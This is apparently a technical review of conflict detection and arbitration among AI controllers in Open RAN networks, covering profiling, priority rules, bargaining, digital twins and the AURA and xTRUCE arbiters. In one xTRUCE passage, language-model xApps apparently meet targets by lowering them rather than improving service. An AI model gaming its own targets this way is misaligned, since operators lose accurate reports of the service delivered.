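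An operator that acted on XAI4C's diagnoses would be wrong about four times in ten, and might restrict an energy-saving controller when the weather had caused the problem. The scores could still help an engineer decide which setting to examine first.

### Reconstructing hidden links

Zolghadr and colleagues try to learn the links between settings and KPIs from data. They use a graph neural network, which combines the data at each point of a graph with data from neighbouring points:

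1. Each point holds the values of all settings and KPIs at one moment. Lines connect it to the moments just before and after.
2. The network combines each moment's values with those of its neighbours and learns to reproduce the original values.
3. Software calculates how strongly each pair of quantities in the output is correlated, and draws a link if the correlation is above 0.5.
4. The software adds the known links from the subscriptions and searches the graph for patterns that indicate a conflict.

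In an implicit conflict, one application's decisions trigger another's even though the two share no setting. For example, one application changes a slice's capacity, which affects users' throughput. Another application monitors throughput and responds by moving phones to other cells.

With 450 samples and 600 rounds of training, the method reconstructed the whole graph correctly. But the researchers generated the data from an existing conflict model with four applications, seven settings and four KPIs. They chose the settings' values at random and calculated the KPIs using the model's equations. Data from a real network are harder to interpret, because changes in traffic can make unrelated quantities look linked.

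Correlation can also miss real links. If coverage is 0.5 at a tilt of 2 degrees, 0.9 at 6 degrees and 0.5 at 10 degrees, its correlation with tilt is zero, although tilt affects coverage. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.5 by experiment and could check the result against the true graph, which an operator does not have.

*Conflict Detection in AI-RAN* (Santos, Zolghadr and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, replaces the graph neural network with two smaller networks, one for settings and one for KPIs. It also selects links without a manually tuned threshold. Using data from the same equations, the two networks needed 15 rounds of training to detect every implicit conflict, compared with 208 for the older method.

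However, the training data included the correct answers, in a table of which of the seven settings affected which of the four KPIs. The method is meant to discover unknown links, but the test shows only that the networks can reproduce the 28 answers they were given.

Researchers use artificial data partly because real conflicts are hard to capture and label. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) explains that running several xApps together does not guarantee that an indirect or implicit conflict will occur. If one does, it must be correctly identified before it can serve as a test case. Wadud and colleagues found no suitable collection of labelled conflicts in the literature. They describe one study with real operator data, in which Armstrong and co-workers at Ericsson used records from about 800 cells to predict how a configuration change would affect KPIs.

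### When a controller learns or is replaced

All these methods depend on knowing something about the applications in advance:

| Method | What it needs to know | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Command checks | Which settings limit one another | Real radio link, with conflicts built into the test |
| PACIFISTA | How each application behaves in each set of conditions | Emulator, mostly with random scripts |
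| Prediction from timing | The same, plus how often each application acts | Emulator, two applications |
| XAI4C | How the controller made decisions when service was good | Simulation |
| Graph reconstruction | Which settings and KPIs each application uses | Artificial equations |

A controller's profile goes out of date if the controller keeps learning. Suppose an energy saver gave a slice about 30 PRBs when engineers profiled it, but has since learned to give the slice only 20. PACIFISTA would still approve it as a good match for an application that needs 30. Wadud and colleagues conclude that operators cannot list the conflicts of learned controllers at design time, because the controllers learn the relationship between settings and KPIs themselves.

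XAI4C could mistake further training for a conflict, because its SHAP scores change when the controller's model changes. If the controller had already adapted to an energy saver when the earlier scores were computed, the conflict between the two would look normal. A replacement controller has no earlier scores to compare against.

Replacing one application can also invalidate the profiles of the others. Each PACIFISTA profile depends on the settings that the application didn't control during the tests, including any that varied. If engineers profiled a slicing application with the antennas tilted at 4 to 6 degrees and a new tilt controller sets them to 8, they need to profile the slicing application again, even though its software hasn't changed.

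Graph reconstruction should work better when a controller is replaced, because the effect of tilt on coverage depends on the site, not on the application that changes the tilt. The operator could keep the learned links and update only the subscriptions. But the new controller may use angles that never appeared in the old data, where tilt has effects that are missing from the graph. Subscriptions can also be misleading, because a learning controller may start to rely on a KPI it used to ignore while its subscription stays the same.

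The number of possible combinations also makes conflicts hard to find. According to Wadud and colleagues, suppliers already design RICs for potentially hundreds of xApps. A hundred xApps form 4,950 pairs, and checking pairs is not always enough. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, the cell could have met any two of the 40 percent guarantees, but not all three. Checking every group of three among a hundred xApps would mean checking 161,700 groups.

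An operator can at least detect when a profile is out of date. Brach del Prever and colleagues recommend making a new profile if many of an application's decisions no longer fit the old one. The operator could run this comparison continuously and also require a new profile whenever the hash of the model file changes. A controller that updates its model every night would then need new sandbox tests every day. Freezing the model between tests may be more practical.

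## How does an arbitration layer choose between competing goals?

When two controllers conflict, an operator can keep one out of the network, as PACIFISTA does, or run both and let an arbiter decide which actions take effect. The arbiter needs a rule for trading one goal against another. A single controller with two goals needs the same kind of rule, and the options are easier to follow with a single controller.

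### One controller with two goals

Suppose a controller must choose between two transmit-power settings for a cell. Engineers have scored both from 0 to 1 on throughput and on energy saving. The last two columns show each setting's weighted sum of the scores, first with equal weights and then with 0.7 for throughput and 0.3 for energy saving.

| Setting | Throughput | Energy saving | Equal weights | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
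|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (high power) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| B (low power) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The arbitration layer chooses B with equal weights and A with the other pair of weights. The choice changes at a throughput weight of 0.625, so an operator that enters 0.65 instead of 0.6 gets A instead of B.

The result also depends on how the engineers scaled the scores. If they had measured energy saving against a range twice as wide, A would score 0.1 and B 0.35, and equal weights would choose A by 0.5 to 0.475. Physical units make a weight easier to interpret. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* scores a power setting as

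score = throughput in megabits per second − w × transmit power in watts

Here w is the throughput that the operator would give up to save one watt. In that study, one cell's power could range from 0.01 to about 40 watts. With w = 0.05, full power is worth using if it adds 2 megabits per second. With w = 5, it has to add about 200.

Under a hard constraint, the controller has to meet a minimum for one goal and then optimises the other. A throughput floor of 0.7 rules out B, so the controller chooses A however much energy A uses. With a floor of 0.5, both settings qualify and the controller chooses B because it uses less energy. Unlike in a weighted sum, energy savings can't make up for throughput below the floor. With a floor of 0.95, neither setting qualifies, so the designers have to decide in advance what the controller should do when this happens.

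Under a strict priority order, the controller compares the settings on the most important goal and uses the next goal only to break ties. With throughput first, it chooses A. It would do the same if A were ahead by only 0.001, even though B saves far more energy. Designers can avoid this by ranking targets instead of goals. For example, if the controller must first reach a throughput of 0.5 and then save as much energy as possible, it chooses B.

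The operator should set the weights, floors and order, because these settings determine how much service its customers lose to save electricity. Accepting a supplier's default values leaves that decision to the supplier.

### What O-RAN specifies

When there are several applications, each has a trade-off built in from training, and the arbiter has to reconcile their proposals. The O-RAN specifications provide for a conflict mitigation function in the near-real-time RIC to do this. According to *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN*, O-RAN's technical reports on conflicts between xApps define the conflict types and give high-level procedures for detecting, resolving and avoiding them, but no algorithms.

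The architecture specification for this RIC had reached version 7.00 by 2025, the edition that Brach del Prever and colleagues cite. In August 2026, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *xTRUCE*, listed four questions that the standards still leave open:

- Which limits may the arbiter never relax?
- If it cannot meet every target, which ones should give way?
- What should it send to the base station if it runs out of time?
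- What should it report back to the applications?

O-RAN also lets an xApp ask for guidance before it acts. O-RAN Software Community's *Conflict Management via E2 Guidance* (2023) describes an early version for the project's open-source RIC:

1. The xApp sends a request that names a phone and the settings it wants to change.
2. A conflict manager checks whether another application has recently changed those settings or asked about them.
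3. The manager replies whether the change may cause a conflict, and can list the settings involved.
4. If there is no conflict, the manager records the settings as in use and starts a timer. The record lapses when the timer runs out.

In this version, asking was optional. If an xApp sent a command without asking, the manager recorded it but did not block it. The procedure also favoured whichever xApp asked first, regardless of its importance. It covered only direct conflicts, and support for whole cells and slices had not yet been added.

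The main field in the reply was also misleading. It was named "isRequestConflicting", but "true" meant the command would not cause a conflict. A developer who relied on the name would have built an xApp that acted only when its command would cause a conflict.

### Priority rules on real equipment

A stricter design by Adamczyk and Kliks sends every control message through the conflict mitigation function before it reaches the base station, so it doesn't depend on the xApps' cooperation. Researchers tested this design at an Open Testing and Integration Centre, a laboratory that the O-RAN Alliance has approved for testing products from different suppliers.

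In *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) report a test at a Virginia Tech centre near Washington. They describe it as the first test of any conflict-mitigation method with a real radio link between base station and phones. One indoor base station served two slices, and two xApps set each slice's share of the PRBs every ten seconds. One xApp favoured slice A when it had more phones, and the other always divided the PRBs equally.

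With one phone in each slice, both xApps requested an equal split. When a third phone joined slice A, the first xApp's formula gave that slice (2/3 + 1/2) ÷ 2, or 58 percent, while the second xApp still requested 50 percent. The arbiter settled the conflict by always rejecting the second xApp's command. The table gives averages in megabits per second over ten runs with the arbiter and ten without.

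| | No arbiter | Priority rule |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput per phone | 14.16 | 15.05 |
| Standard deviation over time | 2.96 | 0.65 |

The priority rule made throughput 78 percent less variable. The gain in average throughput is less certain, because the average ranged from 10.7 to 17.6 across runs that used the rule.

Always rejecting the second xApp has almost the same effect as switching it off. The test therefore shows that an arbiter can intercept commands on real equipment and stop two xApps from overwriting each other, but not that it favoured the right one. The size of the original swings is also hard to explain. In one run without the arbiter, the throughput of the phone in slice B moved between about 10 and 24 megabits per second, although the two formulas would have moved that slice's share only between 42 and 50 percent.

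*Enabling Experimentation and Evaluation of xApp Direct Conflict Detection and Mitigation* (Sultana, 2025), a master's thesis on the same testbed, added two more arbiters. One let the xApps take turns in ten-second windows. The other used reinforcement learning to find the allocation with the smallest weighted distance from the xApps' requests.

| Arrangement | Average throughput (megabits per second) |
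|---|---|
| One xApp alone | 15.7 |
| Two xApps, no arbiter | 12.7 |
| Taking turns | 12.9 |
| Priority rule | 15.1 |
| Learned arbiter | 15.1 |

The last two arbiters should perform almost equally, because a weighted sum of distances from two requests is smallest at the request with the larger weight. Suppose the requests are 58 and 50 percent, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Granting 58 gives a penalty of 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, granting 54 gives 4, and granting 50 gives 4.8. With two xApps, an arbiter perfectly trained to minimize this penalty would reproduce the priority rule.

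Each standard deviation the thesis also reports equals the difference between that arrangement's average and the average for one xApp alone, so it can't measure stability. For two xApps without an arbiter, for example, 15.702 − 12.738 = 2.964. The averages need caution too, because the conference paper gives 14.16 for the case without an arbiter, while the thesis gives 12.738.

Rahman, Duque and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict Mitigation of xApps and Interoperability of O-RAN Components*, ran an energy-saving xApp against a throughput-maximising one on a distributed hardware testbed. They report that prioritising critical requirements kept the network stable and kept high-priority services meeting their performance targets.

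A priority rule intervenes in every conflict it detects, even when the conflict does little harm. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) proposes to estimate first whether intervening is worthwhile:

net benefit = expected loss if left alone − loss that remains after intervening − cost of intervening

If a conflict would lower performance by 5 units, and intervening would itself lower it by 4 and still leave a loss of 2 from the conflict, the net benefit of intervening is −1, so the arbiter should leave the conflict alone.

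### Bargaining over a setting

A bargaining method looks for a value that suits both applications, whereas a priority rule discards one application's request. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2023), in *Conflict Management in the Near-RT-RIC of Open RAN*, multiply the applications' scores for each possible value and choose the value with the largest product. For the two power settings above, the products are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for A and 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for B, so the method chooses B. Multiplying protects the application with the lower score, because a score near zero keeps the product low even when the other score is high. When the operator wants to favour one application, the method uses a weighted sum instead.

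The arbiter obtains the scores by proposing values, and each application replies with the KPIs it expects. Suppliers have a reason to exaggerate, because an application that forecasts terrible results for every value except one will pull the outcome towards that value. An operator could discourage this by comparing the forecasts with the actual results.

Wadud and colleagues tested the method on invented equations in which each KPI follows a bell curve. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee that it would work in a real network, and that bargaining among many xApps might take longer than the near-real-time RIC allows.

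Their next method, *QACM* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2024), chooses the value that meets the minimum service requirements of the most xApps. If the throughput and energy-saving xApps each need a score of at least 0.5, A satisfies one of them and B satisfies both. If the throughput xApp needs 0.8 instead, each setting satisfies one. An arbiter could then compare the shortfalls and choose B, which misses the throughput target by 0.2, over A, which misses the energy-saving target by 0.3.

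QACM maintained the xApps' service requirements better than two benchmark methods, both with and without priorities. But if every application counts equally, QACM can favor three minor ones over one that protects emergency calls, so the operator still has to set weights. QACM also has to predict how each value would affect every xApp's KPIs. Cinemre and colleagues consider reliable predictions hard to obtain because radio conditions keep changing.

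### Trying both actions in a digital twin

Instead of relying on the applications' forecasts, an arbiter can try each proposal in a digital twin. Giannopoulos, Spantideas and colleagues (2025), in *COMIX*, tested this with two reinforcement-learning xApps that control transmit power. One maximises the total data rate. The other maximises data rate per watt and may give users as little as 80 percent of the rate they ask for. The twin calculates the effect of both proposals, and the arbiter applies the one that does better under the operator's policy. The researchers compared five policies:

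- the highest total data rate
- the lowest total power
- the highest data rate per watt
- the fewest users below 2 megabits per second
- the fewest users below 2 megabits per second per watt

The simulation had three radio units and 12 moving users, and ran for 200 episodes of 100 steps each. In the baseline, the latest command took effect, which amounted to choosing between the xApps at random. All five policies used less power than the baseline. Data rates hardly changed, and only the first policy improved them.

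The arbiter chose the energy-saving xApp most of the time, so running that xApp alone might have achieved much of the saving, but the comparison does not include this case. The twin was also the simulator used to train both xApps and run the test, so its predictions were not checked against a real network.

One of the scoring formulas can fail to distinguish between proposals at high power, a flaw that an audit should catch. When two proposals leave the same number of users short, the arbiter is supposed to choose the one with the lower total power p, so the formula subtracts 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−p)). In the paper's example, this term is 0.88 at 2 watts and 0.95 at 3 watts, so the lower power wins. But each of the three radio units can transmit up to 80 watts. At both 40 and 80 watts, the term equals 1 to more than 15 decimal places, and an ordinary computer would treat the proposals as tied.

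*Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* tested an arbiter when its digital twin made wrong predictions. The arbiter chooses among 21 power levels between the two requests and stops relying on the twin when the prediction errors grow. Regret is how far the chosen level's score falls below that of the best available level. On a scale where 1 is the difference between the best and worst levels, the average regret was 0.017, compared with 0.159 for a selector modelled on COMIX. When the twin's value for the neighbouring cells' power was wrong by 10 decibels, monitoring the errors cut the regret from 11.19 to 0.55 units, where one unit is equivalent to 1 megabit per second.

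This arbiter needs an accurate twin at the start, when it collects the results it will later fall back on. It also maximises a total over seven cells without setting a minimum for users at cell edges.

### Choosing which applications run

Cinemre and colleagues trained a scheduler that decides which xApps are active but doesn't change their commands. In their simulation of four radio units and 16 users, one xApp set the transmit power for each block of capacity, and the other assigned the blocks to users. Each was trained while the resource controlled by the other was divided equally. Without coordination, the power xApp might allocate power to a block that the other xApp had assigned to nobody. Running both this way reduced performance by 5 percent with light traffic and slow users, and by 16 percent with heavy traffic and users moving at 45 metres per second.

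The scheduler made a new choice every second, based on the average user speed and the amount of traffic. The first version chose one or both of the learned xApps, and if it switched one off, that xApp's last settings stayed in force. This version did better than running both xApps without coordination but worse than running either one alone. The second version could also replace either xApp with a simple equal division, and it achieved the highest total data rate.

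The scheduler needed a sensible default for each setting because an inactive xApp's decisions stay fixed and go out of date as users move.

Another approach merges the applications. *xApp Distillation* (Erdol, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the records of several xApps, including network conditions, actions and outcomes, to train a single model that keeps their abilities. In the paper's simulations, other conflict-mitigation schemes caused up to six times as many outages as this model did.

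Merging xApps into one model removes the conflict between them, but the model still has to trade energy against throughput. It makes that trade-off internally, so the trade-off doesn't appear in a log of proposals and rejections. Cinemre and colleagues add that the result depends on the quality of the original xApps, and that the operator may have to repeat the merging when network conditions change. The operator would also have to repeat it to replace one of the xApps.

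The simulations compare ways of finding a compromise, mostly with good predictions of what each action will do. The hardware tests at Virginia Tech ran under real radio conditions, but their conflict was simple enough for a fixed rule to solve. Both kinds of test give an operator reason to check how well one application does alone before adopting an arbiter. In the thesis and in the scheduler study, one application alone did better than some of the arrangements that coordinated two.

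### When the operator's own goals conflict

Operators increasingly state goals as intents, such as "cut energy use by 20 percent" or "keep every ambulance connected", and let software choose the settings. Conflicts can then arise before any settings are chosen, because two intents can be impossible to satisfy together even if every application works perfectly.

*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* describes how O-RAN's reports treat conflicts between the policies and configuration changes that rApps request. The RIC can settle policy conflicts by priority, or let a new policy replace an old one. For configuration changes, the operator can rank the KPIs or set targets for them. The RIC can then accept one request, reject all of them, postpone a decision or notify those involved. Wadud and colleagues found few studies on rApps, among them AURA, which limits how often rApps may change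 a setting.

xTRUCE, the arbiter that Xia and colleagues designed, applies intents to conflicts between xApps. An rApp translates the operator's intent into KPI targets, priorities and rules. The xApps, which may use language models, then propose targets such as a data rate for certain users, and the arbiter works out the settings itself. It distinguishes three kinds of limit:

| Kind of limit | Example | Who can relax it |
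|---|---|---|
| Physical | A cell's maximum power | Nobody |
| Operator's rule | A guaranteed rate for protected users | Only the operator |
| xApp's target | A higher rate for those users | The arbiter, in order of priority |

If the arbiter can't meet all the mandatory targets, it minimises the sum of the squared shortfalls for the highest priority, then does the same for the next priority without making the first worse. Suppose a cell can deliver 30 megabits per second, and two xApps each have a target of 20. If they have equal priority and weight, each falls short by 5, because 5² + 5² = 50 is less than 10² + 0² = 100. If one has a higher priority, it gets 20 and the other gets 10. The arbiter handles optional targets, such as energy saving, last.

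After each decision, the arbiter issues a "conflict certificate", which lists the missed targets, the shortfalls and the limits that caused them. The xApps can use it to revise their requests, and the operator can use it to reconsider its priorities.

Xia and colleagues tested xTRUCE in simulations with live language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and over the air with open-source base station software. Protected users always received their guaranteed service, even when the models' proposals were badly wrong. With certificates, the language models corrected their unrealistic targets within three rounds. Targets went unmet in 24 to 29 percent of rounds, compared with 79 to 99 percent in the benchmark modes.

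Part of that improvement may come from lower targets instead of better service. If an xApp's users get 10 megabits per second and it lowers its target from 20 to 10, the target is met, but the users get the same service as before. An operator should therefore log every revised target and judge the service against the original intent.

### Who checks the arbiter?

Cinemre's scheduler, Sultana's arbiter and Erdol's merged model are all learned controllers, and each takes over decisions from several others. A mistake by one of them could do more harm than a mistake by any application it manages. It seems circular to make learned controllers safe by adding another one.

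One option is to keep the arbiter simple, for example by using a priority rule. An auditor can read such a rule quickly and test every case, but the rule may discard a request that the network could have granted in part.

Another approach is to limit what a learned arbiter can choose. The better version of the scheduler has only four options, because it chooses between a learned xApp and an equal division for each of two settings. Engineers can test all four under many conditions before release. Testing every option gets harder with more applications, since ten applications that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations.

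The third approach lets untrusted software make proposals but gives it no power over the limits. In xTRUCE, the language models can propose anything, but a fixed program checks each action before the base station receives it. If the optimisation takes too long, the arbiter uses a standby action it has already checked, repeats the previous action if the limits still allow it, or falls back on a conservative baseline. In the over-the-air test, it issued a safe action every 100 milliseconds, although the full calculation occasionally overran.

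The proof of safety holds however poor the proposals are, provided that at least one action always satisfies both the physical limits and the operator's rules. But if a protected user drives into an underground car park, the guaranteed rate may need more power than the cell has. Even if the cell has enough, the rule limiting how much power can change in one step may block the increase. In either case, no permitted action exists and the proof no longer applies. An operator needs to decide beforehand which rule to relax.

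The fixed program also relies on measurements. In the multi-cell version, it calculates each user's data rate using the interference from the previous step as if it were current. If a neighbouring cell raises its power in the meantime, a user's rate can fall below the guaranteed minimum even though the action passed every check. An auditor of such an arbiter has to examine the limits, the radio model and the age of the data, but can largely ignore the language models.

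## Can controllers that each work well make the network unstable together?

Two controllers can make a network unstable if each keeps correcting for the other's changes. Old measurements make this more likely, because a controller that can't yet observe the effect of its last change may make the same change again. The setting then overshoots, and the correction can overshoot in the other direction.

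Even one controller can make the network unstable if it acts on old data. Suppose a slice needs 30 PRBs and has 28. Every 5 seconds, a controller adds 2 PRBs if its data show too few and removes 2 if they show too many, but the data are 7 seconds old.

| Time | PRBs shown in the data | Action | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 28 | Add 2 | 30 |
| 5 seconds | 28 | Add 2 | 32 |
| 10 seconds | 30 | None | 32 |
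| 15 seconds | 32 | Remove 2 | 30 |
| 20 seconds | 32 | Remove 2 | 28 |
| 25 seconds | 30 | None | 28 |
| 30 seconds | 28 | Add 2 | 30 |

The setting swings between 28 and 32 forever, although 30 was right from the start. A dwell time of 8 seconds stops the swings because it blocks the change at 5 seconds. By 10 seconds the data show 30 PRBs, so the controller does not change the setting.

### Two controllers in one cell

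On the slice-quota testbed of *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Natanzi and Tang studied two controllers that affect each other in this way. One protects a slice whose delay should stay below 18 milliseconds, and the other saves energy by limiting the cell's total capacity. They can set off the following loop:

1. Delay on the protected slice exceeds the limit, so the delay controller raises the slice's quota.
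2. The slices now use less than 72 percent of the permitted capacity. The energy controller treats the rest as waste and lowers the cap.
3. If the quotas add up to more than the new cap, the base station scales them all down.
4. Delay rises again, and the delay controller responds.

Both controllers follow fixed rules and act every five seconds, and neither receives any information about the other. Natanzi and Tang chose simple controllers so that they could attribute any instability to the interaction and not to a complicated learned policy.

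Their remedy is an arbiter called AURA. A controller has to declare which setting it wants to change and by how much, and AURA approves the change only if it passes three checks:

- Feasibility: the quotas must fit under the cap, the cap must not exceed the cell's 51 PRBs, and the protected slice must keep a minimum quota.
- Dwell time: nobody has changed the same setting in the last 8 seconds.
- Minimum change: the change is at least 1 PRB.

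When proposals that arrive together conflict, AURA gives priority first to actions that restore a broken service limit, then to throughput, and last to energy saving. Its checks don't depend on how a controller reached its decision, so they would also work for a learned controller.

### What happened in the experiment

The testbed had one cell, two software phones and a simulated radio link. Each run lasted six minutes. Traffic to the protected slice's phone rose from 15 to 22 megabits per second for 90 seconds, fell back for a minute, then did the same again. Natanzi and Tang compared four arrangements, running each five times. "Settled" swings exclude the first 40 seconds.

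| | Fixed settings | Delay controller alone | Both controllers | Both with AURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled swing of the protected slice's quota (PRBs) | 0 | 19.0 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| Settled swing of the cap (PRBs) | 0 | 0 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| Swing of the cap in the second traffic cycle (PRBs) | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Delay violations, protected slice | 82.8% | 81.7% | 84.5% | 92.9% |
| Throughput violations, second slice | 0.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% | 0.3% |

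AURA kept both settings almost constant and protected the second slice. The evidence that the two controllers destabilised each other is weaker. Natanzi and Tang rely mainly on the cap changing when both controllers ran but not when the delay controller ran alone. Only the energy controller can change the cap, so the cap could not have changed without it.

The comparison needs a run with the energy controller alone, which would probably have moved the cap too. The quota test measured 43.1 megabits per second for 38 PRBs. At that rate, the two phones' starting traffic of 30 megabits per second needs about 26 PRBs, or 55 percent of the starting cap of 48. This is below the 72 percent target, so the energy controller would have begun lowering the cap even on its own. How much the cap would have moved after the first 40 seconds is unknown.

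A single controller was also enough to harm the second slice. The slice's throughput fell below the minimum of 8 megabits per second more often with the delay controller alone than with both controllers. The protected slice's quota also swung further with one controller than with two.

The quotas may not explain the lost throughput. If the delay controller raised its slice's quota from 22 to 48 PRBs while the second slice's stayed at 18, scaling both to fit under a cap of 48 would leave the second slice about 13 PRBs. In an earlier check with two phones, a phone with a quota of 13 received 19.1 megabits per second, well above the minimum. The simulated radio link sometimes starved one phone and may be responsible, but processor use during these runs averaged only about 10 percent, far below the level at which the researchers had seen that problem.

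Delay exceeded its limit more than 80 percent of the time in every arrangement, including the one with fixed settings. Natanzi and Tang attribute this to noisy delays in the simulated radio link. Giving the protected slice much more capacity reduced violations only from 82.8 to 81.7 percent, so the delay controller kept requesting more.

Delay violations were highest with AURA, although the paper's abstract describes the protected slice's compliance as unchanged. To find out why violations increased, the researchers fixed the settings at the values where AURA had settled. Violations were then 87.0 percent, so the settings may explain part of the increase. The researchers suspect the changes AURA still made during the runs caused the rest, but five runs are too few to be sure.

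### Does the theory predict these swings?

Natanzi and Tang argue that without an arbiter, the settings enter an endless cycle whose swing is at least

step size × ⌈loop delay ÷ action period⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The loop delay is the time before a controller's data reflect its last change, which they estimate at 7 seconds. With an action period of 5 seconds, 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 rounds up to two stale steps. Each step is 2 PRBs, so the predicted swing is at least 4.

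In the second traffic cycle, the cap swung by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 PRBs in the five runs. Natanzi and Tang count the three runs with any movement as support for their theory, but only one of them reached the predicted minimum of 4 PRBs. In two runs the cap did not move at all, which would be impossible in an endless cycle. The average settled swing of 8.4 exceeds 4, but it includes the first traffic cycle. If the swing is the difference between the highest and lowest values, a cap that drifted steadily from 48 to 40 would count as a swing of 8 even though it never reversed direction.

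The prediction also holds only if the loop's gain, the factor by which a disturbance is multiplied on each trip around the loop, is above 1. The researchers did not measure the gain. Suppose the delay controller adds 1.5 PRBs to the quota for every PRB the cap loses, and the energy controller lowers the cap by 1 PRB for every PRB the quota gains. The gain is then 1.5 × 1 = 1.5. If the cap starts 2 PRBs below its balance point, the quota rises to 3 above its balance point, the cap falls to 3 below, the quota rises to 4.5 above, and so on.

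Each trip pushes the quota up and the cap down, so the settings run away and do not yet swing back and forth. The runaway ends when a setting reaches its limit, and both settings might then stay where they are. The published proof, which is only a sketch, does not cover this possibility. According to the proof, the sequence must eventually repeat because there are finitely many settings, and it cannot come to rest because the balance point is unstable, but the settings could still come to rest at a limit.

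The theory assumes that a larger quota reduces delay. In the testbed experiment a larger quota barely reduced it, so the loop may hardly have existed there.

### What the convergence proof guarantees

A second theorem states that if the network uses AURA and the dwell time is longer than the loop delay, the approved changes eventually stop and the settings end up close to a point that satisfies the feasibility rules. The 8-second dwell time meets this condition, and the test software blocked any arbitrated run with a dwell time below the estimated 7 seconds.

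The feasibility rules do not include the delay limit, the throughput minimum or the energy target. The starting settings, with quotas of 22 and 18 under a cap of 48, already satisfied the rules, so an arbiter that refused every proposal would have given the same guarantee. Natanzi and Tang acknowledge that the theorem guarantees a feasible result, not the best one. An operator could still easily take "convergence" to mean that the service will recover.

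The proof also has a gap. It requires every approved change to improve the most important unmet goal without harming a more important goal that the network already meets. Natanzi and Tang argue that the feasibility check would reject any other change, but this check only compares the quotas with the caps. If the quotas add up to 40, a controller could lower the cap from 44 to 42, raise it again ten seconds later, and repeat this for ever. Every change would pass all three checks, even if delay got worse each time the cap fell.

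Another weakness is that each setting has its own dwell time. If the delay controller raises the quota at 0 seconds, the energy controller may lower the cap at 1 second, using data from before the quota changed. The 8-second dwell time prevents repeated changes to one setting based on stale data, but these two controllers affect each other through different settings. A safer rule would start the dwell time for both settings whenever either one changes. *Large-scale wireless network management via Open-RAN Tandem Apps* (2026) uses a rule of this kind for switching cells on and off. After any change, the rule blocks further switching of the cell and its neighbours for a fixed period.

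The dwell time played little part in the experiment. Of the 548 proposals that AURA rejected, 537 failed the feasibility check and 11 failed the dwell-time check. None failed the minimum-change check, because the controllers always moved by 2 PRBs. If AURA stopped at the first failed check, some of the 537 might also have broken the dwell time. Still, most of the benefit may have come from the rule that the quotas must fit under the cap, and a run with that rule alone would have shown whether it did.

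The settled values help explain the large number of rejections. The quotas of 26 and 18 use up the whole cap of 44, so the delay controller cannot raise its quota and the energy controller cannot lower the cap. The settings were stable mainly because neither controller could make these changes. In five six-minute runs, two controllers that each made one proposal every five seconds would make 720, so AURA may have rejected about three-quarters of all proposals.

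This deadlock also undermines the priority order. Restoring a broken delay limit should come before saving energy, but AURA applies this order only to proposals that arrive together. Once the energy controller has lowered the cap, AURA rejects a later request from the delay controller. Natanzi and Tang suggest letting a controller propose linked changes, such as raising the quota from 26 to 28 and the cap from 44 to 46 in one step. AURA could approve such a combined change, but its current version accepts only one setting per proposal.

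*Type-Safe Decision Frameworks for Agentic 5G Control* (2026) cites AURA as showing on a live system that arbitration removes recurring swings between two controllers. AURA's experiment supports only the narrower claim that an arbiter kept two settings nearly constant in one cell with a simulated radio link.

According to *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026), formal stability guarantees are hard to obtain in O-RAN because controllers work at different speeds, observe only part of the network and face random conditions. The paper recommends approximating stability by limiting how often controllers may act, how large their changes may be and how much of the network they may affect, and by adding margins that prevent quick reversals.

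### How much does a dwell time help?

If a setting must stay unchanged for at least a dwell time T after each change, it can change at most ⌈L ÷ T⌉ times in a period of length L. A cell with a five-minute dwell time can therefore switch on or off at most 12 times an hour, whatever its controller does.

*State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (Ko, Jeong and Hong, 2026) proves this bound and points out that a controller may still reverse a change as soon as the wait ends. Its simulation had seven small cells and 100 users. An energy-saving rApp decided every minute which cells should sleep, and a load-balancing xApp adjusted every second how strongly each cell attracted phones.

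Their earlier work had shown that simple rules for these two tasks can keep undoing each other forever, even when a good setting exists. For example, suppose the energy saver switches off any cell with a load below 50 percent, and the load balancer has brought two cells to 45 percent each, a setting that serves everyone. The energy saver switches one off. Its users are further from the remaining mast and need more PRBs there, so they add 60 percentage points of load instead of 45, bringing the remaining cell to 105 percent. The first cell has to come back on, the load balancer evens out the load, and the cycle starts again.

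The table compares a pair of controllers that follow simple rules with a pair trained by reinforcement learning. Both pairs had a five-minute dwell time. A switch-off counts as reversed if the same cell came back on within six minutes, at most a minute after the dwell time ended.

| Permitted share of poorly served users | Rules: switch-offs per hour | Rules: reversed | Learned: switch-offs per hour | Learned: reversed |
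|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6.7 | 67% | 9.3 | 41% |
| 5% | 11.4 | 80% | 8.7 | 33% |
| 10% | 17.7 | 89% | 7.0 | 25% |

Controllers using simple rules reversed most switch-offs almost as soon as they were allowed to. The dwell time slowed this cycle but did not remove its cause. The pair of learned controllers, which had trained together, reversed a smaller share of switch-offs. Under the strictest limit, however, they also switched cells off more often, so reversals fell only from about 4.5 to 3.8 an hour.

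A longer dwell time would reduce reversals but also delay useful changes. Under AURA, a controller that proposes a change every 5 seconds can make one only every 10 seconds, because a proposal 5 seconds after the last change comes too early. Raising a quota from 22 to 30 in steps of 2 would then take 30 seconds from the first change to the last, which is a long time for a slice that is already exceeding its delay limit.

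### When a controller gets a new partner

Controllers that trained together may not work well with others. Ko and colleagues tested this by forming 20 pairs from energy savers and load balancers that had trained separately. The test allowed at most 5 percent of users to be in outage or receive less than 80 percent of the data rate they needed. The energy saver exceeded this limit in 10 of the 20 pairs when its penalty weight was fixed.

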